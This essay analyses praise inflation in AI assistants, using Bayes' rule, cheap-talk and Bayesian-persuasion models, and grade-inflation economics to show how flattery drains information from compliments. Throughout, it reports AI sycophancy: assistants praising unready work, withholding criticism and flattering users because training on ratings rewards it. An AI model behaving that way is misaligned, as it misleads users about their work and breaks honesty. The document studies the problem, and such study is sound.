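# Praise inflation and the informational value of an AI assistant's approval

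## How much a compliment tells you

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for judgments as well as facts. They might ask whether a cover letter works, whether a business idea is sound, or whether leaving a job is wise. Praise inflation is an upward drift in those judgments, so that ordinary work receives praise that people once kept for exceptional work. In the extreme, nearly all work receives it. This makes a favourable judgment less informative, because a user who reads "this is excellent" has to wonder how often the same assistant would have written the same thing about worse work.

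Researchers treat praise inflation as one form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or praise users more than the facts warrant. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 researchers who work on sycophancy or related topics. Of the researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% attributed it mainly to training on human preferences, which rewards answers that people rate highly. About three quarters thought that users prefer sycophantic answers.

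Praise, or approval, is a favourable verdict on the user's work, idea or decision. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "That is a brilliant insight", which rates the user's thinking, with "I understand why you feel that way", which validates an emotion without rating anything. Praise also differs from agreement, in which the model adopts the user's claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a false claim that it would otherwise have contradicted. An assistant can therefore reject a user's conclusion and praise the reasoning behind it in the same reply.

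### The argument in its strong form

The worry about flattery is much older than computers. Around AD 100, Plutarch distinguished flatterers from friends. A Time essay about AI models quotes his description of the flatterer, whose "object is to please in everything he does". A friend does what is right, whether or not it is welcome. Developers now make a similar distinction. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's guidelines for its models call for "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

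Applied to AI, the argument is that an assistant praises bad work as well as good, because praise pleases people. A user therefore cannot tell from a compliment's wording whether it is deserved, so the compliment gives no reason to think the work good. Even deserved compliments become uninformative, because the assistant also flatters other people's bad drafts.

The premises show only that the assistant sometimes praises bad work, as every judge does, so it doesn't follow that its compliments are worthless. That depends on how often it praises bad work compared with good work. With Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, we can use this comparison to calculate how much a compliment should change the probability that the work is good.

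### One short story, three assistants

A user has drafted a short story and asks an assistant whether it is good enough to submit to a magazine. Suppose that 3 in 10 such drafts are, so the prior, the probability that the story is good before the user hears any verdict, is 30%. The assistant's hit rate is the probability that it praises a good draft, and its flattery rate is the probability that it praises a draft that is not good. Suppose the hit rate is 95% and the flattery rate varies.

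Out of 1,000 such drafts, 300 are good, and the assistant praises 285 of them. If its flattery rate is 5%, it also praises 35 of the 700 that are not good. Of the 320 praised drafts, 285 are good, so a compliment raises the probability that the user's story is good from 30% (the prior) to 89% (the posterior). At a flattery rate of 50%, the assistant praises 350 of the 700, and the posterior is 285 in 635, or 45%. At 95%, it praises 665 of them, and the posterior is 285 in 950, or 30%, the same as the prior.

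With *p* for the prior, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the flattery rate, the rule is:

P(good | praise) = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds that the story is good start at 3 to 7, and a compliment multiplies them by *h*/*f*, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the compliment tells you. A published novelist who starts from a prior of 80% ends up more confident than a beginner after the same compliment, but the compliment multiplies the odds by the same factor for both. If the ratio is 1, the compliment doesn't change the odds.

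A second measure, from information theory, also covers unfavourable verdicts. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer to the user's question is "no" seven times in ten, so the uncertainty is slightly less than one bit, at 0.88 bits (−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7). The information in the assistant's verdict is the average amount by which it reduces that uncertainty.

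| Flattery rate | Likelihood ratio of praise | Chance the story is good after praise | Chance it is good after criticism | Information in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 89% | 2% | 0.62 bits |
| 50% | 1.9 | 45% | 4% | 0.16 bits |
| 95% | 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 bits |

The strong argument is exactly right in the bottom row, where the hit rate equals the flattery rate and praise is independent of quality. An assistant that praises everything fits this case, but so does one that praises a random fifth of good drafts and a random fifth of bad ones. In the rows above, praise becomes less informative as the flattery rate rises. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% already removes more than a third of the information the assistant supplies.

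The argument is also very nearly right when the assistant praises almost everything. An assistant cannot praise more good drafts than exist, so the posterior cannot exceed the prior divided by the share of all drafts that the assistant praises. If it praises 95% of drafts, a compliment can raise the probability that the short story is good from 30% to at most 31.6%. A user can calculate this limit from the prior and the overall praise rate, without knowing which drafts deserved praise.

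Even well short of that, a compliment can carry some information and still be useless for the user's decision. Suppose the user will submit the story only if it is more likely good than not. Once the flattery rate passes about 41%, praise no longer raises the probability that the story is good above one half, so the user won't submit it whatever the assistant replies. For this user, the strong argument holds in practice from 41% upwards, though in theory it holds only from 95%.

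These figures all assume that the user knows the two rates. A user who mistakes the 50% flatterer for the 5% flatterer will put the chance that the story is good at 89% when it should be 45%. Discounting, which means believing a compliment less because the speaker is known to flatter, corrects the estimate to 45%. It does not recover the lost information, so the user still does not know whether the story is good.

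A user can't learn the rates from a single conversation, because they describe what the assistant does across all its conversations. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives a related reason for holding the model to a stricter standard of honesty than many people hold each other to. Claude talks with so many people that it is "in an unusually repeated game", in which a falsehood that seems kind at the time can damage trust later.

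"Good" also needs a fixed meaning. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that praise for solving 5 + 5 may suit a child but would be sycophantic towards a mathematics professor, so they judge praise by comparing the quality of a contribution with the ability one would expect of the person. That is a sensible test of manners, but the user asked whether the story was good enough to submit. A first-time writer whose draft far exceeds expectations may well deserve "impressive work" and still have a story that no magazine would take. As an answer to the user's question, a favourable verdict on an unready draft is flattery, even if it would be fair as encouragement.

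### What a flatterer's criticism is worth

Flattery reduces the information in praise much more than in criticism. At a flattery rate of 50%, the assistant criticises 365 of every 1,000 drafts, and only 15 of those are good. A user who hears criticism from it should lower the probability that the story is good from 30% to 4%. At a flattery rate of 5%, criticism would lower it to 2%, a difference that doesn't matter for most purposes.

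The contrast is sharper in bits of relative entropy, which measure how far a single verdict moves the user's belief. A compliment from the 5% assistant moves it by 1.11 bits, and one from the 50% assistant by 0.07. Criticism moves it by 0.39 and 0.32 bits respectively. The extra flattery therefore reduces the effect of a compliment by about 94% and that of criticism by less than a fifth. A verdict from the 50% assistant still provides 0.16 bits on average, and more than 70% of that comes from criticism, although criticism makes up little more than a third of its verdicts.

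This happens because a flattering assistant has a motive to praise a bad story but none to criticise a good one. If it never criticised a good draft, any criticism would prove the draft was bad. This would hold even at a flattery rate of 95%, where a compliment would raise the probability that the story is good only from 30% to 31%. Criticism is uninformative in the bottom row of the table only because the assistant there criticises 5% of both good and bad drafts.

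A writer who would submit any story with at least a one-in-five chance can use the 50% flatterer's feedback. The prior of 30% is already enough to submit on, so the flatterer's compliments don't change the decision, but its criticism should stop the writer from sending the story out.

As flattery spreads, though, criticism loses its value, slowly at first and then quickly, because the assistant criticises fewer drafts and unfair criticism makes up more of the total. At a flattery rate of 90%, the assistant criticises only 85 drafts in 1,000, including the same 15 good ones, so a criticised draft has an 18% chance of being good.

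The user also has to be able to recognise criticism, which an assistant can withhold without giving any compliments. The experts Ye and colleagues surveyed rated behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while subtler behaviours directed at the user as a person, including leaving out feedback that might hurt, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Their effects on the user are more alike than those ratings suggest, because a user who takes the absence of complaint for approval will treat withheld criticism as a compliment. This raises the flattery rate even when the assistant says nothing insincere.

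### Inflation and compression

Real assistants rarely choose between just two verdicts. They praise by degrees, and the strength of the praise can be informative even when every verdict is favourable, so the strong argument need not apply.

Suppose an assistant scores stories out of ten and, out of kindness, adds two points to every score, so a 4 becomes a 6. This is inflation, and a user who knows about it loses no information, because they can subtract the two points to recover the exact honest score. A user who doesn't know about it will overrate every draft, but can still tell which of two drafts is better because their order is unchanged.

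If an assistant adds two points to every score but can't go above 10, stories that deserve an 8, a 9 or a 10 all receive a 10. A user who sees a 10 can conclude only that the story deserved at least an 8, even if they know about the added points. This compression of different qualities into one score does the most harm to the writer of the best story, who gets the same score as the writer of a merely strong one. If the assistant added five points instead, every story that deserved a 5 or better would score 10.

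The 50% flatterer also loses information, because it gives half of the unready drafts the same verdict as the good ones. A user who knows the rate can work out that a praised draft has a 45% chance of being ready, but not whether a particular draft is ready.

Words of praise form a scale, as numbers do, and "exceptional" is near the top. An assistant that calls weak drafts "promising", decent ones "strong" and the best ones "exceptional" never gives an unfavourable verdict, but a user who has learned how it uses these words can tell that "promising" means a draft is weak. The strong argument treats all praise as one signal, so it holds for an assistant that calls all three drafts "exceptional" but not for this one, even though this one also praises everything.

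A third kind of assistant falls between those two, with praise that rises only slightly as quality improves. Vennemeyer and colleagues found roughly this in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose average praise rose about fourfold while the praise that the contributions warranted rose nearly 200-fold. A listener could in principle correct for the narrow range, but single replies vary around the average, and the narrower the range, the more easily that variation hides the difference between a good draft and a very good one. A user with one reply about one story can't average out the variation.

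Anthropic's check for sycophancy includes whether Claude gives "praise proportional to the merit of ideas", according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026. Praise can inform a listener without being proportional, as long as better work reliably earns warmer words and the listener knows the rule the assistant follows. Someone asking about a short story for the first time does not know that rule, and has to take "exceptional" at its ordinary meaning.

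## Economic models of a speaker who wants to please

The short-story example took the flattery rate as given, but economists can derive it from the speaker's motive. They specify what the speaker wants the listener to believe, usually assume that the listener knows this, and work out which messages can still be informative. The listener needs no record of past verdicts, because they can infer from the motive how the speaker chooses them.

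Most of these models concern cheap talk, messages that a speaker can send without effort or penalty and that the listener cannot verify. An assistant's verdict on a story fits this description fairly well, because "excellent" is no harder to generate than "not ready", and a user who could check the verdict probably would not have asked for it.

### Why the warmest word covers the most ground

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Its main theorem is correct, but the proof had errors, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired. In the version that most applications use, a story's quality *q* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker sees *q*, but the listener knows only the range. After hearing the speaker's message, the listener chooses an estimate *a*. The listener wants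 the estimate to be accurate and loses (*a* − *q*)². The speaker wants the listener to overrate the story by an amount *b*, called the bias, and loses (*a* − *q* − *b*)². Both of them know *b*.

Suppose *b* is 1/20, so that a speaker with a story worth 0.50 wants the listener to believe it is worth 0.55. If the listener takes reported numbers at face value, the speaker reports 0.55. A listener who expects this subtracts 0.05, so the speaker reports 0.60, and the listener subtracts 0.10. At every step, one of them has a reason to adjust again, so exact reports can't last.

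A speaker who wants to please can still be believed if the reports are vague. When there are only a few broad messages to choose from, exaggerating means moving up to the next one, which may give a higher impression than the speaker wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), the speaker in effect names only the interval in which the quality lies.

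A listener who hears an interval estimates its midpoint. A speaker whose story sits exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between them, so the speaker's ideal estimate, the boundary plus *b*, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. With *b* = 1/20, that difference is 0.2, so three intervals have widths *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. The widths must add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13. Four intervals won't fit, because the added widths alone would total 1.2.

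The speaker therefore has three usable messages, which we can call "weak" (0 to 0.13), "decent" (0.13 to 0.47) and "excellent" (0.47 to 1). The listener's estimates after hearing them are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. When a story is worth 0.45, the speaker would like the listener to believe 0.50. The estimate after "decent" is 0.20 away from that and the estimate after "excellent" is 0.23 away, so the speaker says "decent" even if it doesn't value honesty. If the story were worth 0.48, the speaker would say "excellent".

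More than half of all stories get the warmest word. After hearing it, the listener's typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.15, four times the error after "weak". The 50% flatterer's criticism was also more informative than its praise, but that asymmetry was assumed, whereas here it results from the speaker's motive.

| Bias *b* | Messages | Range of the warmest message | Share of the listener's uncertainty (variance) that remains |
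|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% |

The table describes the most informative equilibrium at each bias. Even a speaker who wants an overestimate of one point in a hundred has to use a single message for the top quarter of the scale. At *b* = 1/4, a second interval would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, so only one message remains and it carries no information. Economists call this babbling, and the listener ignores it.

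Babbling is also possible at every smaller bias, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* (2024) notes. If the listener ignores the speaker's messages, the speaker has no reason to make them informative, and if they aren't informative, the listener is right to ignore them. So the table gives the best outcome the two can reach, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

The bias does not help the speaker. A listener who knows *b* is right on average after every message, so the speaker never gets the overestimate it wants and also loses from the vagueness of its messages. At *b* = 1/20 the speaker's average loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the listener could rely on exact reports.

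### Pleasing about one story, and about two

Crawford and Sobel's speaker cares somewhat about the truth, and would not want the listener to believe that a story worth 0.3 is worth 0.9. A speaker who cares only about pleasing would want this, because they prefer a higher estimate however good or bad the story is.

Suppose a speaker cares only about pleasing the listener, and the listener knows this. If two messages led the listener to different estimates of a story's quality, the speaker would always send the one with the higher estimate, whether the story was good or bad, so that message couldn't be evidence of a good story. The only consistent outcome is that every message leaves the listener's estimate where it started. For a single story and a speaker of this kind, this proves the strong argument against AI praise, which is that it carries no information.

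In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) proved that a speaker who always wants higher estimates can still make credible comparisons when there are two stories. Suppose the stories' qualities are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the speaker says only which story is better, the listener estimates 2/3 for that story and 1/3 for the other. A speaker who wants the total to be high gains nothing by misreporting the order, because that would raise one estimate by 1/3 and lower the other by 1/3, leaving the total at 1.

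A speaker who cares more about one item than another can still be credible if the listener knows about the preference. Suppose the listener's opinion of story A matters four times as much to the speaker as the opinion of story B. A plain "A is better" would not be credible, but a comparison that weights the two qualities differently is. The speaker backs B whenever B's quality exceeds 0.5 + 0.36 × (A's quality − 0.5), and otherwise backs A. If the speaker backs A, the listener's estimate for A rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the estimate for B falls from 0.50 to 0.26. If the speaker backs B, the estimates are 0.44 for A and 0.74 for B. With A weighted four to one, the two outcomes are worth the same to the speaker. In both cases, the listener learns a good deal about B and little about A.

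In the limiting case, the speaker has no stake in B, the dividing line is flat, and the listener learns from the message whether B is above or below average but nothing about A. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare their own draft with a stranger's. If the assistant tends to please the user about their own draft and is indifferent to the stranger's, the theory predicts an honest report only on the stranger's draft. Comparing two drafts by the same user, or two that the user presents as someone else's, is a better test.

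Comparisons can leave both sides better off. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a buyer can take one of a seller's two products or neither. With no information, the buyer rates both at 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which is better, the buyer rates that one at 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. The buyer's lower opinion of the other product doesn't hurt the seller, because the buyer takes one at most.

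The speaker can reveal more when there are more items. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that a speaker who cares about a weighted total of the estimates can reveal nearly everything except that total. This is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a story is ready to submit, because that depends on its level of quality. A ranking gives some information about level if the batch is large. The best of ten independent stories has an expected quality of 10/11, or about 0.91. But ten early attempts by one beginner are not independent, and the best of them may still be poor.

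Advice can also be distorted when the listener can reject every option. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che and colleagues study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which alternative is best but is keener for one of them to go ahead. Some alternatives sound more attractive than others when recommended, so the adviser has a reason to recommend those too often. Similarly, an assistant whose replies lean towards getting the user to submit something could favour the draft whose recommendation is easiest to believe.

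### When lying costs the speaker something

In pure cheap talk, the words are interchangeable. The three-message equilibrium would stay the same if "weak" and "excellent" swapped places, as long as both sides knew. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) note in *Bayesian Bullshit* that the cheap-talk model therefore has no liars, because lying requires a common understanding of what words mean. Praise inflation requires one too, because we can only say that praise has drifted upwards if we have some idea of what "excellent" used to mean or ought to mean.

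*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives messages literal meanings again. Every message claims some quality, and claiming *m* for a story worth *q* lowers the speaker's payoff by *k*(*m* − *q*)². The loss might be guilt, a penalty if someone finds out, or the labour of faking evidence. A large enough loss holds exaggeration down, but a moderate one still leaves plenty of inflation.

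With *b* = 1/20 and *k* = 1/4, Kartik's formulas give a story worth 0.10 a score of 0.24, one worth 0.40 a score of 0.59, and one worth 0.70 a score of 0.90. Stories of different quality get different scores up to a quality of about 0.80, so the listener can work out a story's exact quality from its score. Above that, every story gets a 1, and the listener can't tell them apart.

The speaker wants the listener to overestimate a story's worth by only 0.05, but ends up adding nearly 0.20 to most scores, all of which the listener subtracts. Scoring honestly would be worse for the speaker. If the speaker gave a story worth 0.59 an honest 0.59, the listener would still subtract the usual inflation and believe it was worth 0.40. An honest assistant would have the same problem with users who were used to flattering ones.

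Stories pool at the top because each score has to be high enough to set a story apart from the ones just below it, and the scores eventually reach the top of the scale. This is compression again, now caused by the speaker's incentives. It is much milder than under cheap talk, where 19% of the listener's original uncertainty remained and "excellent" covered more than half of the stories. Here less than 1% remains, and the pool covers the top fifth.

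Lying costs also make communication possible at higher values of *b*. Under cheap talk the listener learns nothing once *b* reaches 1/4, but in the equilibria Kartik studies the threshold rises to *k* + 1/4. The scores approach the truth as *k* grows. When *k* is close to zero, nearly everyone claims the top score, and any remaining information comes from the accompanying remarks. For example, "A triumph, and I'd send it out tomorrow" and "A triumph, with some lovely passages" give the same score, but a practised listener may infer different verdicts from them.

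### Listeners who believe what they hear

In the models so far, no listener takes the speaker's messages literally. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add credulous listeners. Their main example is a stock analyst who addresses a whole market and cares about its average reaction. A share *s* of the listeners take every message literally, and the rest know the analyst's bias and allow for it. Another example is academic advisers who inflate grades and write overly positive letters of recommendation.

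In the simplest version the message is *q* + *b*/*s*. Suppose half the listeners are credulous, so *s* = 1/2, and *b* is 1/20 as before. The speaker describes a story worth 0.50 as a 0.60. The credulous half believe 0.60, and the others subtract 0.10 and believe 0.50. The average belief is 0.55, which is what the speaker wanted. Unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker's bias raises the listeners' average belief.

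The inflation is inversely proportional to the share of credulous listeners. If one listener in ten is credulous, the speaker has to add 0.50 to move the average by 0.05. In this model, warning the public about flattery therefore helps those who learn to discount it and doesn't hurt those who already did, but the remaining believers hear more exaggerated claims and end up further from the truth.

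A speaker can add 0.50 to every story only if the scale has no top, and Kartik and colleagues stress that their result depends on this. A stock price may have no upper limit, but praise does, because a speaker soon runs out of superlatives. According to Kartik's paper, when the scale has a top, the possibility of a credulous listener affects the speaker much as a lying cost does, and the best stories again all get the highest rating.

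Credulity also affects whether a firm has a reason to remove bias. If all investors see through a biased analyst, the bias only makes communication less clear, and the analyst's firm should want to remove it, for example by splitting its research from its investment-banking business. If some investors are credulous, the firm can profit from the bias and may not remove it voluntarily. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for regulation. The same reasoning would apply to a company selling a flattering assistant, if the flattery brings it more business from credulous users.

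### Reputation, and the honest adviser who praises too little

A speaker who will talk to the same listener again has a reputation to protect. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes Joel Sobel's 1985 model of repeated cheap talk, in which a good adviser tells the truth and a bad adviser has interests opposed to the listener's. The bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build trust, and lies when the gain is worth losing that trust, so concern for reputation makes a bad adviser more honest, at least for a while.

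Morris dropped the assumption that the good adviser tells the truth. One of his examples is a journal referee who may be biased in favour of a paper, and the model is easily applied to stories. Suppose half of all stories are good, and the adviser's opinion of a story is right with probability 0.9. With probability 0.8 she is honest, meaning that she wants exactly what the writer wants. Otherwise she is a flatterer, who always wants the writer to think the story is good. The writer later finds out how good the story was, revises his view of the adviser, and asks her about another one.

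If the honest adviser reports her opinion and the flatterer always praises, a compliment raises the probability that the story is good from 50% to 77%. Criticism lowers it to 10%, because only an honest adviser criticises. If the writer were 50% sure that the adviser was honest, instead of 80%, a compliment would raise the probability only to 63%.

The verdict also changes how much the writer trusts the adviser. Criticism proves that she is honest, whether the story is good or bad. Praise for a story that turns out to be bad cuts his trust in her from 80% to 29%. Praise for a story that turns out to be good still cuts it to 78%, because flatterers praise good stories more reliably than honest advisers, who sometimes misjudge them.

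An honest adviser who expects to be useful in future has a reason to criticise a story she likes. If she does this often enough, her criticism stops being reliable as well. Morris showed that when reputation matters enough to her, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which her advice carries no information. In his repeated model, she cares about her reputation only because she wants people to heed her good advice later.

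With the numbers above and a flatterer who always praises, an honest adviser who likes the story does better by criticising it only if the next decision matters to her more than about 42 times as much as this one. That seems unlikely for a friend reading a friend's stories. Claude, which Anthropic describes as being in "an unusually repeated game", is closer to meeting this condition, because its future conversations vastly outnumber the present one. Reputation would then give such an assistant a reason to be honest but also a reason to hold back praise. Morris notes that letting the listener learn about the adviser also has two benefits, since flatterers behave better and the listener finds out who they are. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm depends on the parameters.

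### A speaker who commits to a known rule

All the speakers so far choose their words after reading the story, which makes them hard to trust. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) studied a speaker who commits to a rule beforehand and can't depart from it, a model economists call Bayesian persuasion. Fréchette (2017), in slides comparing models of communication, places it beside cheap talk. The listener can't verify the message in either model, but the speaker is fully committed in Bayesian persuasion and not committed at all in cheap talk.

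Take the short story again. The prior is 30%, and the user submits if the probability that the story is good is at least one half. The speaker wants the user to submit regardless. An honest rule would praise the 3 good drafts in every 10, and the user would submit those. The speaker can do better by also praising 3 of the 7 bad ones. A praised draft is then good with probability exactly 3/6, so the user submits it, and the speaker gets 6 submissions in 10 instead of 3. A fourth bad draft would push the posterior below one half, and the user would submit nothing. (The earlier limit of 41% on the flattery rate was slightly lower than 3/7, which is 43%, because the assistant there praised only 95% of the good drafts.)

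The user learns something from this speaker. Praise raises the probability that a draft is good from 30% to 50%, criticism lowers it to zero, and the verdict carries 0.28 bits on average, compared with 0.16 bits from the 50% flatterer. But the advice doesn't improve the user's results. If a good submission counts as +1, a bad one as −1 and no submission as 0, a user with no advice submits nothing and gets 0. With this advice, the user submits 6 of every 10 drafts, 3 good and 3 bad, and still gets 0. The honest rule would have given the user 3 for every 10 drafts.

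The user's zero gain depends on the speaker knowing exactly how sure the user needs to be. A user who would submit at a one-in-five chance would have submitted everything anyway, and gains from the same rule because it weeds out 4 bad drafts in 10. A user who insists on a 60% chance ignores the praise, so the speaker gets no submissions.

The rule works only because the speaker can't go back on it. Otherwise the speaker would praise the other 4 bad drafts too, since praise leads to submissions, and the user would realise this and stop listening. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) varied how firmly speakers were bound to their rules in laboratory experiments. They found that people responded broadly as the theory predicts, though not everyone did so by the predicted amounts.

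### Who is the speaker in an AI assistant?

In economic models, a speaker has a goal and picks messages to serve it. With an AI assistant, that speaker could be the neural network, the company or the training process. The network writes the reply, but its weights are fixed during the conversation. It can respond to what the user writes, but nothing rewards it at that point for outguessing the user's scepticism. The company has goals but doesn't read what the user submits. Training links the two by increasing the frequency of replies that people rate highly.

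Training on ratings is the most plausible source of an AI assistant's motive to please. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) observe in *The Confidence Game* that tuning on human feedback can give an AI agent an ulterior motive without malice or design. If people rate a reply higher when it praises their story, regardless of the story's quality, training gives the assistant the same payoff as the speaker who cares only about pleasing. If raters also mark down obviously false praise, the payoff includes a lying cost.

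An assistant can have the same payoff as the model's speaker without reaching the same equilibrium. The babbling result requires a speaker who exploits every difference in how the listener reads two messages until no difference remains. Training is cruder, and may greatly increase praise without removing its connection to quality, because a rater who likes compliments may like a fitting one best. In the GPT-5.4 measurements by Vennemeyer and colleagues, praise rose with merit but far too slowly, which looks like a connection that has weakened without disappearing. Showing that training rewarded an assistant for pleasing people is therefore not enough to show that its praise is uninformative.

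In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, listeners are right on average because they know the speaker's bias exactly. This result doesn't carry over to AI assistants. A user has at best a rough idea of the assistant's bias, and the assistant's words have their ordinary meanings, so it is natural to take them literally.

For these reasons the model with credulous listeners seems the closest fit. A company that averages ratings over many users is much like an analyst who cares about the average reaction of a market. If experienced users learn to discount praise and stop giving high ratings for mild compliments, the next round of training favours stronger compliments, which newcomers take literally. Inflation and discounting still drive each other, but from one version of the assistant to the next rather than within a conversation. Pooling at the top applies fully to an AI speaker, since it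 needs only inflation and a scale with a maximum.

An assistant's comparison of two drafts remains credible only if raters are equally pleased whichever draft it ranks higher, because training then gives it no reason to misrank them. Once the user mentions which draft is theirs, raters are no longer indifferent, and training again gives the assistant a reason to favor that draft.

Bayesian persuasion doesn't describe the assistant well, even though fixed weights are a kind of commitment. Between updates the assistant can't decide to praise the other 4 bad drafts. But the commitment helps only if the user knows the rule, and nobody announces it. Training on ratings also isn't designed to produce the 3-in-7 rule. Raters usually judge a compliment when they read it, long before any magazine replies, so their ratings don't train the assistant to stop at the third bad draft.

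Reputation has a similar difficulty. Users attach it to a product name, but the company can replace the model behind that name, and the old model's record is then little evidence about the new one. A public record would help. *Persuasion for the long run* analyses a speaker whose only source of credibility is the wish to maintain a public record of accuracy, and who faces a sequence of listeners who each appear once. If the record consists of coarse summary statistics, as is common online, it can support any form of communication that the speaker prefers to one-off cheap talk, without any loss. For an assistant, these statistics might be its hit rate and flattery rate on work of known quality. But the supported forms include Bayesian persuasion, so a company could publish an accurate flattery rate of 3 in 7 and keep to it, and its praise would still be worth nothing to a user deciding whether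 to submit.

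## University grades and marketplace star ratings

Teachers grading students and clients rating freelancers online are in much the same position as an AI assistant praising a short story. The graders and raters know the work, but the people who rely on their verdicts usually don't, and they often want those people to think well of whoever did it. Both groups have left long records, so we can see what happens to a favourable verdict as more people receive one.

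### Easy grades that employers see through

In *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, Chan, Li and Suen (2007) assume that a school knows which of its students are good, and therefore how many it has in a given year, while employers see only the grades. If a school gives a lot of A's, employers can't tell whether it had a strong year or graded generously.

Suppose a school has 100 graduates a year. Sixty are good in a strong year and 30 in a weak year, and three years in ten are strong. A good graduate is worth $100,000 to an employer and a mediocre one $60,000, and competition forces employers to pay what they expect a graduate to be worth. The school gives either 60 or 30 A's, and B's to everyone else. It wants high salaries for all its graduates, but it values a dollar earned by a good graduate three times as much as a dollar earned by a mediocre one, perhaps because good graduates are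 more likely to become famous or make large donations.

Honest grading can't last here. If employers trusted the school, they would pay every A student $100,000, however many there were. In a weak year the school could then give 30 mediocre students an A and raise each of their salaries by $40,000 without lowering the good students' pay. Giving 60 A's every year can't last either, because employers would pay A students only $86,000, and in a weak year the school would do better to give 30 A's, which employers could trust completely.

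In equilibrium, the school inflates its grades in three of every seven weak years, so half of the years with 60 A's are strong. An A student from a year with 60 A's is good with probability 75% and earns $90,000. When the school inflates, 30 mediocre students gain $30,000 each and 30 good students lose $10,000 each. The school gives the good students' loss three times the weight of the mediocre students' gain, so the two balance and it has no reason to prefer either way of grading.

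Employers here are right on average, like the listener in the cheap-talk model, but the school is worse off than if it could commit to honest grades. In weak years it does no better than an honest school, since it is indifferent between inflating and not. In strong years its 60 good students earn $90,000 when they deserve $100,000. Promising to stop wouldn't help, because outsiders can't check whether a year was strong, and the school would be tempted to inflate again in the next weak year. Chan and colleagues compare the school to a central bank that would gain from a binding promise of low inflation.

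In this example, grade inflation shifts pay from good students to mediocre ones without changing graduates' average pay. Real employers also use grades to decide who does which job, so inflation does further damage by putting people in the wrong jobs.

A school whose claims are more believable inflates more. If strong years came at least half the time, the school in the example would give 60 A's every year. Elite schools can say that most of their students get A's because most are good. Chan and colleagues point out that this is often true, which is why it also works as an excuse. Credulous employers increase inflation too. If a fifth of them took every A at face value, the school would inflate in 71% of its weak years, up from 43%. A risk of exposure reduces inflation, much as a lying cost does, and may explain why grades tend to be higher in the humanities than in physics, where exams measure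 ability more clearly.

Inflation can spread because employers judge a school's grades partly by the grades at other schools. Suppose there are two schools like the one above, except that each has a strong year half the time and weights its good students four to one. Eight times in ten, both have the same kind of year. A school inflates in 24% of its weak years if the other never inflates, and in 46% if the other inflates in half of its weak years. When one school gives many A's, employers are more likely to attribute many A's at the other to a strong year at both, even though they allow for some exaggeration.

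Each school's inflation encourages the other's, so a single change at one can set off a series of rises at both that looks like a trend. Chan and colleagues found that inflation also spreads this way when one school's strong years tend to be the other's weak ones, as when they compete for the same applicants. It does not spread if the schools' strong and weak years are unrelated. Having other schools for comparison still reduces inflation overall, because it gives employers a second clue.

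### Free riders

The school above would inflate grades even if it were the only school. *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) instead attributes inflation to universities sharing a reputation. In its model, firms must pay everyone in the same job the same wage, wherever they studied, so the wage for good jobs depends on the average quality of A students from all universities. Each university is small enough to ignore its own effect on that average.

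Suppose an able graduate produces 1 in a good job, a weak graduate produces nothing in a good job, and anyone produces 1/2 in a lesser job. Firms know exactly how lenient each university is, but they will still put its A students in good jobs as long as at least half of them are able. Every university therefore gives out extra A's until exactly half of its A students are able. A university with 40 able students out of 100 gives A's to those 40 and to 40 others, while one with 20 able students gives A's to those 20 and to 20 others. More renowned universities have more able students, so they inflate more.

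At the first university, the 80 students in good jobs produce 40 and the 20 in lesser jobs produce 10. The total of 50 is the same as if the university had given no grades and everyone had gone into a lesser job. Honest grades would have produced 70. An A still raises the probability that a student is able from 40% to 50%, but using it to assign jobs no longer increases output. The speaker who praised three of every seven bad drafts stopped at the same point, where the listener still acts on praise but gains nothing by it. That speaker got what it wanted, but here the universities end up worse off too, because inflated grades lower the wage for good jobs.

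Yang and Yip objected that schools in an early version of Chan and colleagues' theory inflate grades only some of the time, while real grades stay high year after year. The objection is weaker for a school that often has strong years, because the theory has it inflate every time. The free-rider account better explains why a faculty might want everyone to grade strictly and still grade generously itself. Chan and colleagues assume that employers can't tell how good a school's students are, while the free-rider account assumes that employers know but can't pay accordingly.

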